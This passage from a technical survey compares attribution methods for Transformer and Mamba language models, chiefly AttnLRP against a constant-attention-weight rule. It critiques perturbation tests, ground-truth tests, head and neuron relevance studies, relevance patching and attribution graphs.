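The equal split did best. Holding the gate constant, which gives it no relevance, did worse than leaving the doubling in place, although it worked well on the addition task in the small recurrent networks of Arras and colleagues. Mamba's gate passes through SiLU, so it can be much larger than 1 and may carry content as well as control how much passes.

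The authors didn't test the equal-share rule on the products inside the state update, so the result doesn't show that equal shares would also be better there. They compared constant parameters only with plain gradient × input, which reduced the scores to 0.577 and 0.144. That is strong evidence against unmodified gradients.

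## Which rules identify the inputs a model uses

In Mamba, giving the gate a share of the relevance produced better rankings of the inputs than holding it constant. The same choice arises for attention in Transformers. The constant-weight rule gives no relevance to attention weights, queries or keys, while AttnLRP gives some to all of them, so the two can rank tokens differently. AttnLRP has done better in most published tests. GPT-2 is the main exception, and part of AttnLRP's lead in other models comes from layers other than attention.

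### How a perturbation test works

A perturbation test removes inputs one at a time in order of relevance and records the model's score after each step. The film-review model from the first section gives a score of 1.5 to a review with "brilliant" and "slow". Removing "brilliant" first lowers the score to −0.5, and removing "slow" as well leaves the bias of 0.5. In the opposite order, the score rises to 2.5 and then falls to 0.5.

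If $x^{(k)}$ is the input after $k$ of $K$ removals, the area under a curve is the average score along the way, and the test reports the difference between the two orders:

$$A = \frac{1}{K+1}\sum_{k=0}^{K} f(x^{(k)}), \qquad \Delta A = A_{\text{least relevant first}} - A_{\text{most relevant first}}$$

Here the areas are 1.5 and 0.5, so ΔA is 1. The reverse ranking would get −1, and random rankings average 0.

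The test depends only on the order of the relevances, so it can't show whether they are the right size or add up to the output. Relevances of 100 and 99 would score as well as the correct 2 and −1. AttnLRP can therefore lose relevance in every softmax without lowering its score, as long as the tokens stay in the right order.

### An early result in favour of constant weights

Ali and colleagues ran a variant of this test in 2022. They started with a sentence of blank tokens, restored the real tokens from most to least relevant, and measured the area under the curve of the correct class's probability. On SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, a random order scored .664, gradient × input scored .847, and their two rules together scored .908.

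Nearly all of this gain came from holding the normalisation divisor constant, which gave .907 on its own. Holding only the attention weights constant gave .855.

The .907 variant used ordinary gradients in attention, so it sent relevance to queries and keys. Also treating the attention weights as constants improved the result on all nine datasets, though only by .001 to .015. It helped on all nine in a second test too, which removed tokens in order of increasing absolute relevance and measured how much the logits changed. The largest relative improvement in that test was on SST-2, where the error fell from 1.78 to 1.56.

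The first evidence slightly favoured leaving queries and keys out. But the variant that included them counted every product twice. AttnLRP's equal-share rule corrects this, so the comparison did not test AttnLRP.

### AttnLRP against constant weights

Achtibat and colleagues compared the two directly in 2024. They used 4,000 texts for each language task and 3,200 photographs for the vision models, and removed a token by setting its whole embedding to zero. The table gives ΔA, measured on the logit.

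| Model and task | Gradient × input | Constant-weight rule | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, next word in Wikipedia | 0.18 | 7.85 | 10.93 |
| Llama 2 7B, film reviews | 0.12 | 1.72 | 2.50 |
| ViT-B-16, photographs | 0.80 | 6.06 | 6.19 |
| ViT-L-16, photographs | 1.20 | 6.97 | 7.17 |
| ViT-L-32, photographs | 0.98 | 5.99 | 6.06 |

In the vision models, both methods use the γ-rule for most linear layers. Ali and colleagues proposed the constant-weight rule with the ε-rule instead, and that combination scores only 2.53 on ViT-B-16. Switching to the γ-rule raises the score by 3.53, while changing the treatment of attention adds only 0.13, so how a method handles queries and keys has little effect on the score for image classifiers of this kind.

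In Llama 2, the gap between the constant-weight rule and AttnLRP is large compared with the standard error of about 0.13, and about half of it comes from changing the rule for the gated feed-forward blocks. On Wikipedia, switching only attention to AttnLRP raised the score from 7.85 to 9.49, and switching the gated feed-forward blocks as well raised it to 10.93. On film reviews, the corresponding scores were 1.72, 2.09 and 2.50.

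Achtibat and colleagues extended the constant-weight treatment to the gates, but someone who defends constant attention weights need not accept that extension. The combination that worked best in Mamba, constant parameters with an equal split at the gate, would be a stronger alternative in Llama than the one in the table. Testing it there would also show whether attention still contributes 1.64 when the gates already have the better rule, since each change's contribution might depend on the order in which the changes are made.

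A version of attention rollout that weights each attention map by its gradient, and propagates no relevance, scored 9.79 on Wikipedia. This was higher than both the constant-weight rule and the version that uses AttnLRP's rules only in attention. On film reviews it scored 1.61, lower than both. The Wikipedia result suggests that the constant-weight rule discards useful information about how strongly the output responds to the attention weights.

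### Finding a marked answer

Ground-truth tests use a task in which people know which words ought to matter and check whether those words get the most relevance, without removing anything. Achtibat and colleagues used SQuAD v2, a set of questions about passages in which annotators had marked the answer. For questions that the model answered correctly, they recorded how often the most relevant token lay inside the marked answer.

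| Rules | Mixtral 8x7b | Flan-T5-XL |
|---|---|---|
| Constant-weight rule throughout | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| AttnLRP in attention | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| Also in gated feed-forward blocks | 0.78 | – |
| Also in the expert router | 0.96 | – |

The two methods nearly agree on Flan-T5-XL, which has neither gates nor a router in this comparison. In Mixtral, attention accounts for 0.20 of the 0.46 gain.

A hit rate based on one token is a harsh measure, because a single misplaced score can cause a miss. In the Mount Everest example in Llama 2, the constant-weight rule gave a lot of relevance to the marker that opens every text. If that marker outranks the answer, the result is a miss even if every other word is ranked correctly. A second measure compares all the positively scored tokens with the marked answer. AttnLRP scored 0.72 on this measure in Mixtral, and AtMan, which suppresses each token's attention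 scores in turn, scored 0.83.

The annotators' answer is also only a proxy for what the model used. *Always Keep Your Promises* scores its attributions against both that answer and the one the model chose. For RoBERTa, a later version of BERT, the most relevant token lay in the annotators' answer in 93.7% of cases and in the model's own answer in 97.5%. The difference is partly due to errors by the model rather than by the attribution method. High figures are also easy to reach with RoBERTa because it scores each position as a possible start or end of the answer, so the residual connections lead directly from the score back to the answer's own token.

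### Subjects, verbs and a split between model families

The most informative comparison, by Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), covers six models, with more than 28,000 sentences per model. Two of its five authors also co-wrote AttnLRP. The task is to choose between the singular and plural forms of a verb, as in "the keys to the cabinet are". The sentences come from Wikipedia, and each has at least one noun of the opposite number between the subject and the verb, so the noun nearest the verb is misleading.

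The quantity explained is the logit of the chosen verb form minus the logit of the other form. This difference removes whatever raises both forms equally, such as evidence that a verb comes next. The explanation should identify the verb's subject, which was located with an automatic grammar parser. The next table shows how often the subject was among the two most relevant tokens when the model chose the correct form.

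| Model | Constant-weight rule | AttnLRP | ALTI-Logit | Gradient size | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 0.688 | 0.775 | – | 0.775 | 0.080 |
| BERT large | 0.560 | 0.641 | – | 0.555 | 0.080 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.738 | 0.705 | 0.867 | 0.592 | 0.277 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.823 | 0.779 | 0.885 | 0.579 | 0.277 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.690 | 0.884 | 0.690 | 0.283 | 0.241 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.747 | 0.885 | 0.614 | 0.275 | 0.241 |

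ALTI-Logit is not an LRP method, but it also treats attention weights and normalisation as constant. It splits the logit into the outputs of all the blocks and traces only the attention blocks back to the input tokens. AttnLRP does worse than both ALTI-Logit and the constant-weight LRP rule in GPT-2, but better than both in Llama. It also beats the constant-weight rule in BERT, although in BERT base the gradient's magnitude alone does just as well as AttnLRP.

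Arras, Puri and colleagues say they can't yet explain the split, since the models are built from similar parts. Gated feed-forward blocks could account for some of AttnLRP's lead in Llama, but not for the difference between BERT and GPT-2, since neither has gates. Negative logits can flip GPT-2's heatmaps, but they are an unlikely cause because the explanations start from a difference between two logits.

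The token that opens each text may partly explain the Llama results. In example heatmaps for Llama-3.2-1B, ALTI-Logit gives this token high relevance, as the constant-weight rule did in Llama 2. GPT-2's input normally has no such token. The published scores are consistent with the opening token pushing the subject into second place in some sentences. For the constant-weight rule in Llama-3.2-1B, Arras, Puri and colleagues report a top-two rate of 0.690 and an average of 0.533 for 1 divided by the subject's rank. Together, these scores imply that the subject came first in at most 38% of sentences and second in at least 31%. In GPT-2 small, by the same calculation, the subject came second in at most 24%.

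So in Llama, another token often ranks first under the constant-weight rule. If it is the opening token, leaving it out of the ranking would narrow the gap. This would be easy to check. The explanation is less convincing for BERT, whose input also contains special tokens but whose scores show no clear excess of second places.

Despite that uncertainty, the GPT-2 result deserves weight because it goes against a method that two of the paper's authors had helped develop. It also rules out the simplest interpretation of the 2024 results, that sending relevance through queries and keys always improves the ranking.

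The subject is a reasonable but incomplete answer key. In "the keys to the cabinet", a model may well use the word "to", which indicates that "cabinet" is not the subject, but the test counts relevance on "to" as an error. The test also depends on correct labels. An earlier version of the benchmark marked the first subject in each sentence even when it belonged to another verb, and correcting the labels raised ALTI-Logit's average reciprocal rank in GPT-2 small from about 0.60 to 0.81.

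Arras, Puri and colleagues tried one measure that turned out to be unsuitable. Under this measure, relevance should be positive on the subject and zero or negative on everything else. Every LRP variant did worse than random on it, and the researchers concluded that relevance does not change sign so neatly between the subject and the rest.

You et al., who had proposed none of the competing rules, found that skipping the softmax gave scores closer to the effect of deleting single tokens in BERT, whereas Arras, Puri and colleagues found AttnLRP better in that model. These results don't strictly conflict, because You et al. measured how much each deletion changes the output, while Arras, Puri and colleagues measured where the subject ranks. Which rule is better in BERT therefore depends on the test.

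### Adding relevance for position

Bakish and colleagues compared their position-aware method only with AttnLRP, so their results can't show whether constant weights would have done better. The results do provide indirect evidence about queries and keys, because the rotary encoding in Llama acts only on them. A ranking by positional relevance therefore uses only relevance that arrived through queries and keys, all of which the constant-weight rule would set to zero.

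The table shows results for models fine-tuned to classify film reviews. Activation is the area under the curve as tokens are added back in order of relevance, and error is the mean squared change in the logits in the same test.

| Model | Method | Activation (higher is better) | Error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | AttnLRP | 0.779 | 7.629 |
| Llama 2 7B | Position only | 0.771 | 6.792 |
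| Llama 2 7B | Token and position | 0.796 | 6.521 |
| Tiny-Llama | AttnLRP | 0.803 | 8.065 |
| Tiny-Llama | Position only | 0.788 | 3.918 |
| Tiny-Llama | Token and position | 0.806 | 4.915 |

Position alone comes close to AttnLRP in activation and has a lower error. This suggests that relevance in the query–key path carries information about which tokens matter.

The combined method's gains are uneven. Bakish and colleagues quote an error reduction of 51.41% for Tiny-Llama, but that figure matches the position-only variant, and the combined method's reduction is 39%. For next-word prediction on Wikipedia articles with Llama 3 8B, activation rose only from 0.559 to 0.562. On the DeiT image classifiers, the combined method did better than AttnLRP whenever the least relevant patches were removed first, but did worse in three of the six comparisons that removed the most relevant patches first.

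Some of the improvement may come from discarding negative relevance separately in each layer rather than from position. When Bakish and colleagues stopped doing this, the activation score for Llama 2 fell from 0.796 to 0.759, below AttnLRP's 0.779, while the error stayed slightly below AttnLRP's. Discarding negative relevance in the same way in AttnLRP would be a useful control.

### How far to trust the tests

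Removing a word produces a text unlike the training texts, and the result depends on what replaces the word. Setting a token to zero doesn't remove it from an attention head. Its key becomes 0, so its attention score becomes 0, but the softmax still gives that score a positive weight. For the example head, the table compares the summed relevance of each token's key and value with the effects of two ways of removing the token.

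| | Token 1 | Token 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance, constant-weight rule | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Relevance, AttnLRP | 0.65 | 0.5 |
| Fall in output when key and value become zero | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Fall in output when the token disappears | −1.5 | 0.5 |

When the first token is set to zero, the head attends equally to values of 0 and 4, and the output falls from 2.5 to 2. Removing the first token shifts all the attention to the second and raises the output to 4. The two procedures therefore give the first token's effect opposite signs. Both rules rank the first token above the second, contrary to both procedures. This example shows that a perturbation score depends on the replacement as well as the attribution, and that either rule can be wrong. It has only one head and two tokens, so it doesn't show how often this happens in a trained model.

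Scores from different set-ups are hard to compare. AttnLRP scores 6.19 on ViT-B-16 in the test by Achtibat and colleagues, which sets pixels to zero. It scores 1.46 in *Always Keep Your Promises*, which uses different images and replaces patches with blurred versions. DynamicLRP also scores 1.46 there, but its developers had tuned it to imitate AttnLRP, so the tie is not evidence about the rules.

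Achtibat and colleagues take the difference between the curves for the two removal orders. This largely cancels the damage that any removal would cause, because both curves start with the full input and end with the same empty one. Some of that damage remains because the two orders pass through different partly emptied texts.

Some tests barely distinguish between methods. *HiLRP* examines Faithfulness Correlation, which checks whether masking regions with more relevance lowers the output by more. Across 118 combinations of vision model and method, the average correlation ranged only from −0.072 to 0.085, because masking barely changes the models' outputs. The most extreme averages may be real, but they are too small to be of much use. The paper calls the results indistinguishable from noise because the correlation varies by about 0.23 between single images, but an average over 100 images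 would have a standard error of only about 0.02.

Locating objects in photographs is no better as a test. A fixed blob placed in the centre of the picture, regardless of its content, beat every attribution method on two common measures of overlap with the object. On ordinary vision Transformers, where both rule sets are complete, the most relevant pixel lay on the object in 78 of 100 images for AttnLRP and 70 for HiLRP with ViT-B, and in 84 and 90 with DeiT-B. HiLRP treats attention weights as constants, and each method did better on one model, so these results don't show whether treating them that way helps.

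*HiLRP* instead compares relevance with sampled Shapley values of image segments, which average a segment's effect over many combinations of the others. These values are a better standard than removing segments in a single order, though the removed segments still have to be replaced with something. On a small Swin model, HiLRP's rank correlation with these values was 0.528, compared with 0.192 for integrated gradients, a method that averages gradients along a path from a baseline to the input. The comparison leaves out AttnLRP, so we can't use it to choose between the rules for attention.

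Researchers also tune their own methods and choose the tests for them, which can bias a comparison, but this seems a minor problem in the 2024 one. Achtibat and colleagues searched for good γ values for both LRP methods and found the same settings for each. They also tuned several other competing methods. The ε-rule used in Llama 2 left little to tune. The choice of competing method matters more, as the invented rule for gates shows.

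### Three general objections

The randomisation check replaces a model's trained weights with random numbers. If a heatmap stays the same, it can't be explaining what the model learned. This check is most damaging to the z+ rule, whose heatmaps Sixt and Landgraf found to be nearly the same for different answers. *HiLRP* reports that its heatmaps depend on the learned weights.

Passing the check is little evidence that a method ranks the inputs correctly. Both the constant-weight rule and AttnLRP use the model's weights at every step, so their rankings should change when the weights do, whether or not either ranking is right. Failing the check can also be misleading. These methods multiply a gradient by the input, and residual connections carry the input through even a random network, so the outline of a bright object may remain in the heatmap. The check can help detect a bad method, but it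 can't show which of two plausible methods is better.

LRP may produce different relevance scores for two programs that compute the same function. For example, You et al. showed that AttnLRP's scores depend on the order of multiplication in attention without a softmax. The constant-weight rule has a similar problem, because a program that multiplies keys by values first never computes attention weights, so there is nothing obvious to hold constant.

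If LRP ranks the inputs differently for two programs that respond identically to every change in the text, at least one ranking must misstate which inputs the output depends on most. The difference is easier to defend when LRP is used to study a model's internal steps, since it is meant to describe a computation and the two programs compute their outputs differently. Most current comparisons avoid this problem because they use models with softmax attention.

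**Impossibility.** Conservation can itself make some questions unanswerable. Take a model with a single input $x$, currently equal to 1. One version outputs $x$. The other outputs

$$f(x) = 4\max(0, x) - 6\max(0, x - 0.5)$$

Two models with a single input $x$ can both output 0 at $x = 0$ and 1 at $x = 1$, even though near $x = 1$ the first model's output rises and the second's falls. A method that must assign the whole output to the inputs gives $x$ a score of 1 in both cases, so the score can't show whether raising the input would raise or lower the output. Impossibility theorems extend this idea to models with many inputs, for methods that conserve the total and are also linear, meaning that the explanation of the sum of two models is the sum of their explanations. For some questions about how a model responds to changes, such methods can do no better than guessing.

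LRP avoids the problem in this example if biases may keep their share. In the second model, the linear rule gives the input 4 through the first neuron and −6 through the second, a total of −2, and the bias gets 3. The input's negative score is correct for the effect of small changes. AttnLRP's softmax rule also gives up some conservation to show which way a key pushes the output. But no rule suits every question. Setting the input to zero would lower the second model's output by 1, so the score of −2 has the wrong sign for measuring the effect of removing the input.

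The theorems therefore show that conservation doesn't guarantee a correct ranking of the inputs, and that a test of attribution has to begin with a specific question about the model's behaviour. They don't show that attribution is useless.

### A test that could decide

The dispute is about tokens that influence which other tokens a model attends to, so the test should isolate them. The earlier text about Anna's cat and Ben's dog can serve as a template. Changing "Ben's pet" to "Anna's pet" leaves a natural sentence and should change the answer from "dog" to "cat". Testing many such pairs with varied wording would measure how much the output depends on the name, without blanking or zeroing any tokens. Changing the animal instead would measure the effect of the content that the model copies.

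Each rule's scores would then have to rank the names and animals in the same order as these measured effects. The constant-weight rule should do well on the animals, and AttnLRP needs to do better on the names to justify its extra path. But saturation in the softmax could make AttnLRP miss the names too.

For a fair comparison, both methods would need the same rules for gates, normalisation and linear layers, and the ranking would have to exclude special tokens. The test should cover GPT-2, BERT and Llama, because their results on subjects and verbs differ, and it should be run by people who have not proposed a rule themselves. If AttnLRP ranked the names better in all three families without getting worse on the animals, there would be a strong case for sending relevance through queries and keys. If the constant-weight rule matched it once relevance was split equally at the gates, most of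 the advantage reported in 2024 would come from the feed-forward blocks, and the simpler treatment of attention would be good enough for ranking inputs.

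## What relevance says about heads, neurons and circuits

LRP assigns relevance to every attention head and neuron as it works back to the input words. Researchers use these scores to look for the parts of a model that do a particular job. This works only if a part's relevance predicts the effect of changing it. The best evidence that it does comes from GPT-2 on one narrow task. Most other studies lack a control or test something slightly different.

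### A share of the score and the effect of a change

A head's relevance can differ from the effect of removing it. Suppose a head adds h = 4 to a model's score, and a later neuron adds max(0, 4 − h). The neuron outputs 0, so the score is 4 and LRP assigns all of it to the head, which accurately describes where the score came from. Removing the head sets h to 0, so the neuron outputs 4 and the score stays the same.

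The effect also depends on what replaces the part. In a model without the backup neuron, where the head adds 4 to the score on every text, setting the head's output to zero lowers the score by 4, while replacing it with the head's output on another text changes nothing. The head's relevance is 4 in either case.

A part's share of the relevance equals the effect of setting that part to zero if everything after it responds linearly. Real models don't respond linearly, so the shares have to be checked by intervening on the model. A convincing check needs controls, because removing any large set of heads or neurons does some damage. Removing the parts with the most relevance should do more damage than removing the same number of random parts, and preferably more than removing parts chosen by a simpler measure.

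### Ranking the heads of a translation model

Voita and colleagues used relevance in 2019 to rank attention heads in models that translate from English into Russian, German and French. The encoder of each model has 48 heads, in six layers of eight. Starting from the highest logit at each step of a translation, they added up the relevance of all the neurons in a head's output and normalised the sums within each layer:

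$$\text{relevance of head } h = \frac{\sum_{u \in h} r_u}{\sum_{h'} \sum_{u \in h'} r_u}$$

Here $r_u$ is the relevance of neuron $u$, and $h'$ runs over the heads of the same layer. The final value is the average over all generation steps for a set of sentences.

In each layer, a few heads had much more relevance than the rest. Inspecting their attention weights suggested three roles.

| Role | Criterion | Example of the evidence |
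|---|---|---|
| Positional | The largest attention weight falls on the same neighbouring position at least 90% of the time | The largest weight averages more than 0.8 in every such head |
| Syntactic | The head finds a word's grammatical partner at least 10% more often than a guess from the most common distance | From verb to subject, the best head is right 77% of the time and the guess 45% (film subtitles) |
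| Rare words | The head attends to the least frequent tokens in the sentence | It picks the rarest token in 66% of sentences that contain an uncommon one (film subtitles) |

Relevance mostly agreed with a simpler measure, the average size of a head's largest attention weight. The exception was the rare-word head, which was by far the most relevant head in the first layer of each model. In the model for which the paper compares the two measures, this head spread its attention fairly widely, so ranking heads by the simpler measure would have missed it.

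To check whether the other heads were needed, Voita and colleagues multiplied each head's output by a gate and continued training with a penalty on open gates. The gates ended up almost fully open or almost fully closed. On an English–Russian dataset, removing 38 of the 48 encoder heads lowered the model's BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, by 0.15 from about 29.6. On film subtitles, 4 heads were enough to stay within 0.25 BLEU of the full model. When 17 heads remained, they still covered all the roles, and the specialised heads were removed last.

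This supports the claim that specialised heads matter, but it tests the relevance scores only indirectly. The study compares the roles of the surviving heads with those of the relevant ones, and doesn't report how well a head's relevance predicts the loss from removing it. The positional heads also had the largest attention weights, so attention weight alone might have predicted most of the survivors too.

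The decoder stayed fixed during pruning, which kept the encoder's functions from moving there, but the rest of the encoder continued to train. The remaining heads could therefore take over functions from the removed ones, and some positional heads began to track grammatical relations. The loss of 0.15 BLEU was measured after the remaining heads had adapted. Removing the same heads from the finished model without further training might lower the score much more.

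The normalisation also prevents comparisons between layers. Two heads with relevances of 3 and 1 get scores of 0.75 and 0.25, and so do two heads in another layer with relevances of 0.3 and 0.1. A researcher therefore can't use the scores to decide which 38 of the 48 heads to remove. It is also unclear exactly what the scores measure, because the rules for the softmax and layer normalisation are missing.

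### The source sentence and the words already written

In a 2020 study, Voita and colleagues measured how much the source sentence and the prefix (the part of the translation already written) contribute to each word. They trained English–French models on between 1 million and 30 million sentence pairs and averaged each one's share over 1,000 test pairs. All the pairs in a test set had the same lengths, for example 20 source tokens and 23 target tokens, so that the researchers could compare positions.

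The source's share of relevance fell as the translation got longer and dropped sharply at the end-of-sentence marker. Some of this decline may come simply from the target prefix gaining tokens, because the positive-only rule gives every token a share of zero or more. If relevance were spread evenly over all tokens, 20 source tokens would have 95% of it when the prefix has one token and 48% when it has 22.

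Comparisons between models at the same position avoid this problem. Models trained on more data gave the source a larger share and concentrated it on fewer source tokens. During training, the source's share fell, then rose, then slowly fell again. The shares were already close to their final values after about 20,000 batches.

The researchers studied hallucination, in which a model writes a fluent translation that has little to do with the source. When they replaced the prefix with the beginning of an unrelated French sentence, the source's share of relevance fell sharply, even if the prefix was only one token long. One suspected cause is that standard training always gives the model a correct prefix, so it doesn't learn to rely less on a wrong one. Minimum risk training avoids this by scoring the model's own translations. The model trained this way kept the largest source share when given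 an unrelated prefix.

Voita and colleagues also trained models with 10% of the tokens replaced at random. With an unrelated prefix, replacing target tokens during training raised the source's share, and replacing source tokens lowered it. One would predict both changes, because a model should rely less on an input that was often wrong during training. This gives some reason to trust the differences between models, but not the exact shares, which depend on a rule that ignores negative evidence. The study also did not check the shares by changing the source sentence and measuring the effect on the output.

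### Editing single neurons

Achtibat and colleagues also changed the parts of a model that had high relevance. They gave the language model Phi-1.5 a prompt about where the ice bear lives, which it completed with "Arctic". AttnLRP assigned especially high relevance to neuron 3948 in layer 17. The Wikipedia sentences that activated this neuron most were about cold weather, and its output weights favoured words such as "freezing", "Arctic" and "skiing".

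Using a second prompt, about children who love sugar, they found a neuron for sweets in layer 18. They switched off the first neuron, strongly amplified the sweets neuron and asked the model again where ice bears live. It answered "sweet, sugary treats of the candy store". Amplifying a neuron related to dryness changed the answer to "desert".

The example shows that AttnLRP can lead a researcher to neurons with understandable and controllable effects. It is weak evidence that relevance predicts those effects, because the prompts were selected and the neurons were not compared with random ones or with ones chosen by activation. The candy-store answer also combines two edits. Amplifying a neuron whose output weights favour sweets will push almost any answer toward sweets, whether or not the neuron was relevant to the original answer. Switching off only the cold-weather neuron, over many prompts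 about cold places, would be a better test.

Le and Li (2026), in *CRANE*, ran a larger experiment, with a random control, to find neurons that Llama 2 7B needs for English, Chinese or Vietnamese. They used AttnLRP to compute the relevance of each feed-forward neuron on many texts in each language. They selected neurons whose relevance was unusually concentrated in a few texts of one language, set them to zero and ran a multiple-choice test in each language. The table shows the fall in accuracy in percentage points. Each random set has as many neurons as the set above it.

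| Neurons set to zero | English test | Chinese test | Vietnamese test |
|---|---|---|---|
| "English" neurons | 11.0 | 6.7 | 9.1 |
| Random | 3.3 | 2.9 | 0.4 |
| "Chinese" neurons | 2.1 | 1.6 | 3.8 |
| Random | 2.0 | 3.1 | 1.2 |
| "Vietnamese" neurons | 10.6 | 6.5 | 14.9 |
| Random | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.2 |

The English and Vietnamese sets clearly matter more than random neurons. They also lowered scores far more than neurons selected by an activation-based method, which changed no score by more than 1.2 points. But the Chinese set lowered the Chinese score only half as much as random neurons did, although Le and Li describe their method as consistently better than both baselines.

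The evidence that the neurons are specific to a language is also mixed. Each question has four options, so guessing would get about 25%. The unmodified model scored 45.8% in English and 37.2% in Vietnamese. Removing the English neurons cut its margin over guessing by about half in English and three quarters in Vietnamese. The evidence for the Vietnamese neurons looks stronger. Removing them lowered the Vietnamese score to 22.3%, which is no better than guessing. The effect was even more selective in the chat version of the model, where the Vietnamese score fell by 12.0 points, the English by 2.9 and the Chinese by 2.2, but Le and Li report no random control for that version.

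Another language model graded the base model's answers to open-ended questions from 1 to 10. The same set lowered the scores of its English answers by 1.1 points and those of its Vietnamese answers by only 0.2. The Vietnamese scores started at 1.9, so they could not drop much.

The selection method makes the experiment hard to interpret. Le and Li measured concentration by kurtosis, which is high if a few values lie far from the rest. A neuron with a relevance of 1 on one text in a hundred and 0 on the others has a kurtosis of about 98, compared with 3 for a normal distribution. A neuron that contributes a similarly large amount to every Chinese text can have a much lower kurtosis. The method could miss the neurons that matter most for Chinese, which may be why the Chinese set did so badly. Selecting neurons by their average relevance would test more directly whether relevance predicts the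 damage.

### Raising the relevance of an image

Allouche and Keshet adjust a model's keys and values to increase the relevance of image or audio tokens. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the image tokens' share of relevance rose from 10% to 17% after the adjustment.

The method optimises for a higher image share, so a higher share does not by itself show that the method works. In more informative controls, Allouche and Keshet kept the procedure the same but varied which tokens should gain or lose relevance. They asked LLaVA whether an object was present in a photograph, using only photographs that contained it.

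| Change in relevance | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 83.2 |
| Raise random tokens | 83.4 |
| Raise all image tokens | 90.4 |
| Raise only the tokens that show the object | 92.1 |
| Lower all image tokens | 82.7 |
| Lower only the tokens that show the object | 79.8 |

Raising the relevance of random tokens had almost no effect, so the gain doesn't come from arbitrary adjustments to the keys and values. The results for the object's own tokens are the strongest evidence, because accuracy changed as expected in both directions. In a separate sample of 100 questions, the image's share also rose more in answers that the method corrected (by 0.121) than in those that stayed wrong (by 0.031).

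However, the correct answer in these controls is always yes. An adjustment that made the model more likely to answer yes would raise accuracy without improving its use of the picture. This can't explain the whole effect, because accuracy also rose on the full benchmark, which includes questions about absent objects. But Allouche and Keshet did not run the random and reversed versions on the full benchmark. They also did not test the procedure with attention weights or gradient × input in place of relevance, so it is unclear how much the LRP rules contribute.

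The method can also make a model mention fewer real objects. When LLaVA described photographs, the proportion of sentences that mentioned a nonexistent object fell from 52% to 42.7%, but the proportion of real objects it mentioned also fell, from 75.2% to 72%. Two other models made fewer such errors and mentioned more of the real objects.

### Relevance patching

The most direct test compares relevance with activation patching, a standard way to measure the effect of a part. A researcher runs the model on two prompts, copies one part's activation from the second run into the first and records how the output changes. This requires a separate run for every part. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once by multiplying each change in activation by a gradient. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, replace that gradient with a coefficient from LRP:

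$$\text{attribution patching: } (a' - a)^\top \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial a}, \qquad \text{relevance patching: } (a' - a)^\top \rho$$

Here $a$ and $a'$ are the part's activations on the original and second prompts, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the output being measured. LRP multiplies an activation by the coefficient $\rho$ to get its relevance, so $R_i = a_i\rho_i$. Under gradient × input, $\rho$ would be the gradient and the two methods would be the same. Both need two forward passes and one backward pass.

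Relevance patching takes the coefficient behind a part's share of the score, rather than the share itself, and applies it to the difference in the part's output between two prompts. A head that always adds 4 therefore gets a score of 0, as it does with patching.

The test task is to complete sentences such as "After Tom and Ann went to the shop, Tom gave a book to", where the answer is "Ann". The second prompt in each pair swaps the names' roles, and the output is the difference between the names' logits. The table gives the correlation with activation patching over 100 pairs of prompts, first for attribution patching and then for relevance patching.

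| Model | Feed-forward outputs | Residual stream | Attention outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.20 → 0.99 | 0.75 → 0.97 | 0.98 → 0.96 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.55 → 0.99 | 0.67 → 0.88 | 0.96 → 0.98 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.01 → 0.96 | 0.74 → 0.85 | 0.46 → 0.97 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.91 → 0.95 | 0.39 → 0.77 | 0.94 → 0.96 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.47 → 0.62 | 0.23 → 0.55 | 0.40 → 0.57 |

The residual stream is the token vector to which every block adds its output. Relevance patching did better in every comparison in the table except the one for attention outputs in GPT-2 small. For feed-forward outputs in GPT-2, it turned an unreliable estimate into a nearly perfect one. The correlations for Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, are much lower, so the results for small models may not carry over to large ones.

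These results don't help decide between AttnLRP and the constant-weight rule. *RelP* lists constant attention weights among the available rules, but its experiments used ordinary gradients for attention. In GPT-2, relevance patching differed from attribution patching only in holding the normalisation divisors constant and using the identity rule for activation functions.

The earlier normalisation example shows why a constant divisor can help. Its entries are 1 and 7, and its second output is 7/5 = 1.4. If the second prompt swaps the entries, the root mean square is still 5, so the second output falls to 0.2, a change of −1.2.

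| Patched vector | True change | Estimate from the gradient | Estimate with a constant divisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| (7, 1) | −1.2 | −0.19 | −1.2 |
| (0.5, 3.5) | 0 | 0 | −0.7 |

The gradient does badly on the swap because it extrapolates a small change in the divisor that the full patch undoes. In the second row, the patch halves the whole vector, so the gradient is right and holding the divisor constant gives the wrong answer. Swapping two names probably changes the direction of the model's vectors more than their length, which would favour relevance patching. Prompts that differ more might favour it less.

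The correlations also come from a single task with three sentence templates. They measure only whether the estimates rise and fall with the true effects, so estimates that were all double the true effects would still correlate perfectly.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also searched for the parts of Pythia-70M that make verbs agree with their subjects. Here the parts were features, which are directions in the model's activations that a separately trained network has found and that people can often interpret. The circuits (small sets of connected parts) that they found with relevance patching reproduced the model's behaviour about as well as circuits found with integrated gradients. Relevance patching took much less computation, because integrated gradients needed ten steps along the path between the two prompts.

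### Attribution graphs

Attribution graphs also trace an output back through a model's parts. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) introduced them with an 18-layer language model. The method first builds a replacement model by replacing the feed-forward blocks with a cross-layer transcoder, a network trained to imitate them using features that are easier to interpret than neurons. According to the summary *Paper of the Day*, the method then freezes the attention weights and normalisation divisors for each prompt so that the features affect one another linearly.

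In attention and normalisation, this is the same linearisation as the constant-weight rule. The graph's edges also resemble a step of LRP. They measure the direct effect of each active feature, input token and error node on every other feature and on the output logits, according to the documentation of the software package *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*. In a linear system, that effect is an activation times a weight, which is the term $z_{ij}$ that the linear rule uses to divide relevance.

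The methods differ in how they treat the feed-forward blocks and in what they do with the terms.

| | Constant-weight rule | AttnLRP | RelP as tested | Attribution graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation divisor | Constant | Constant | Constant | Constant |
| Attention weights | Constant | Get relevance | Ordinary gradient | Constant |
| Feed-forward blocks | Original neurons | Original neurons | Original neurons | Transcoder features and error nodes |
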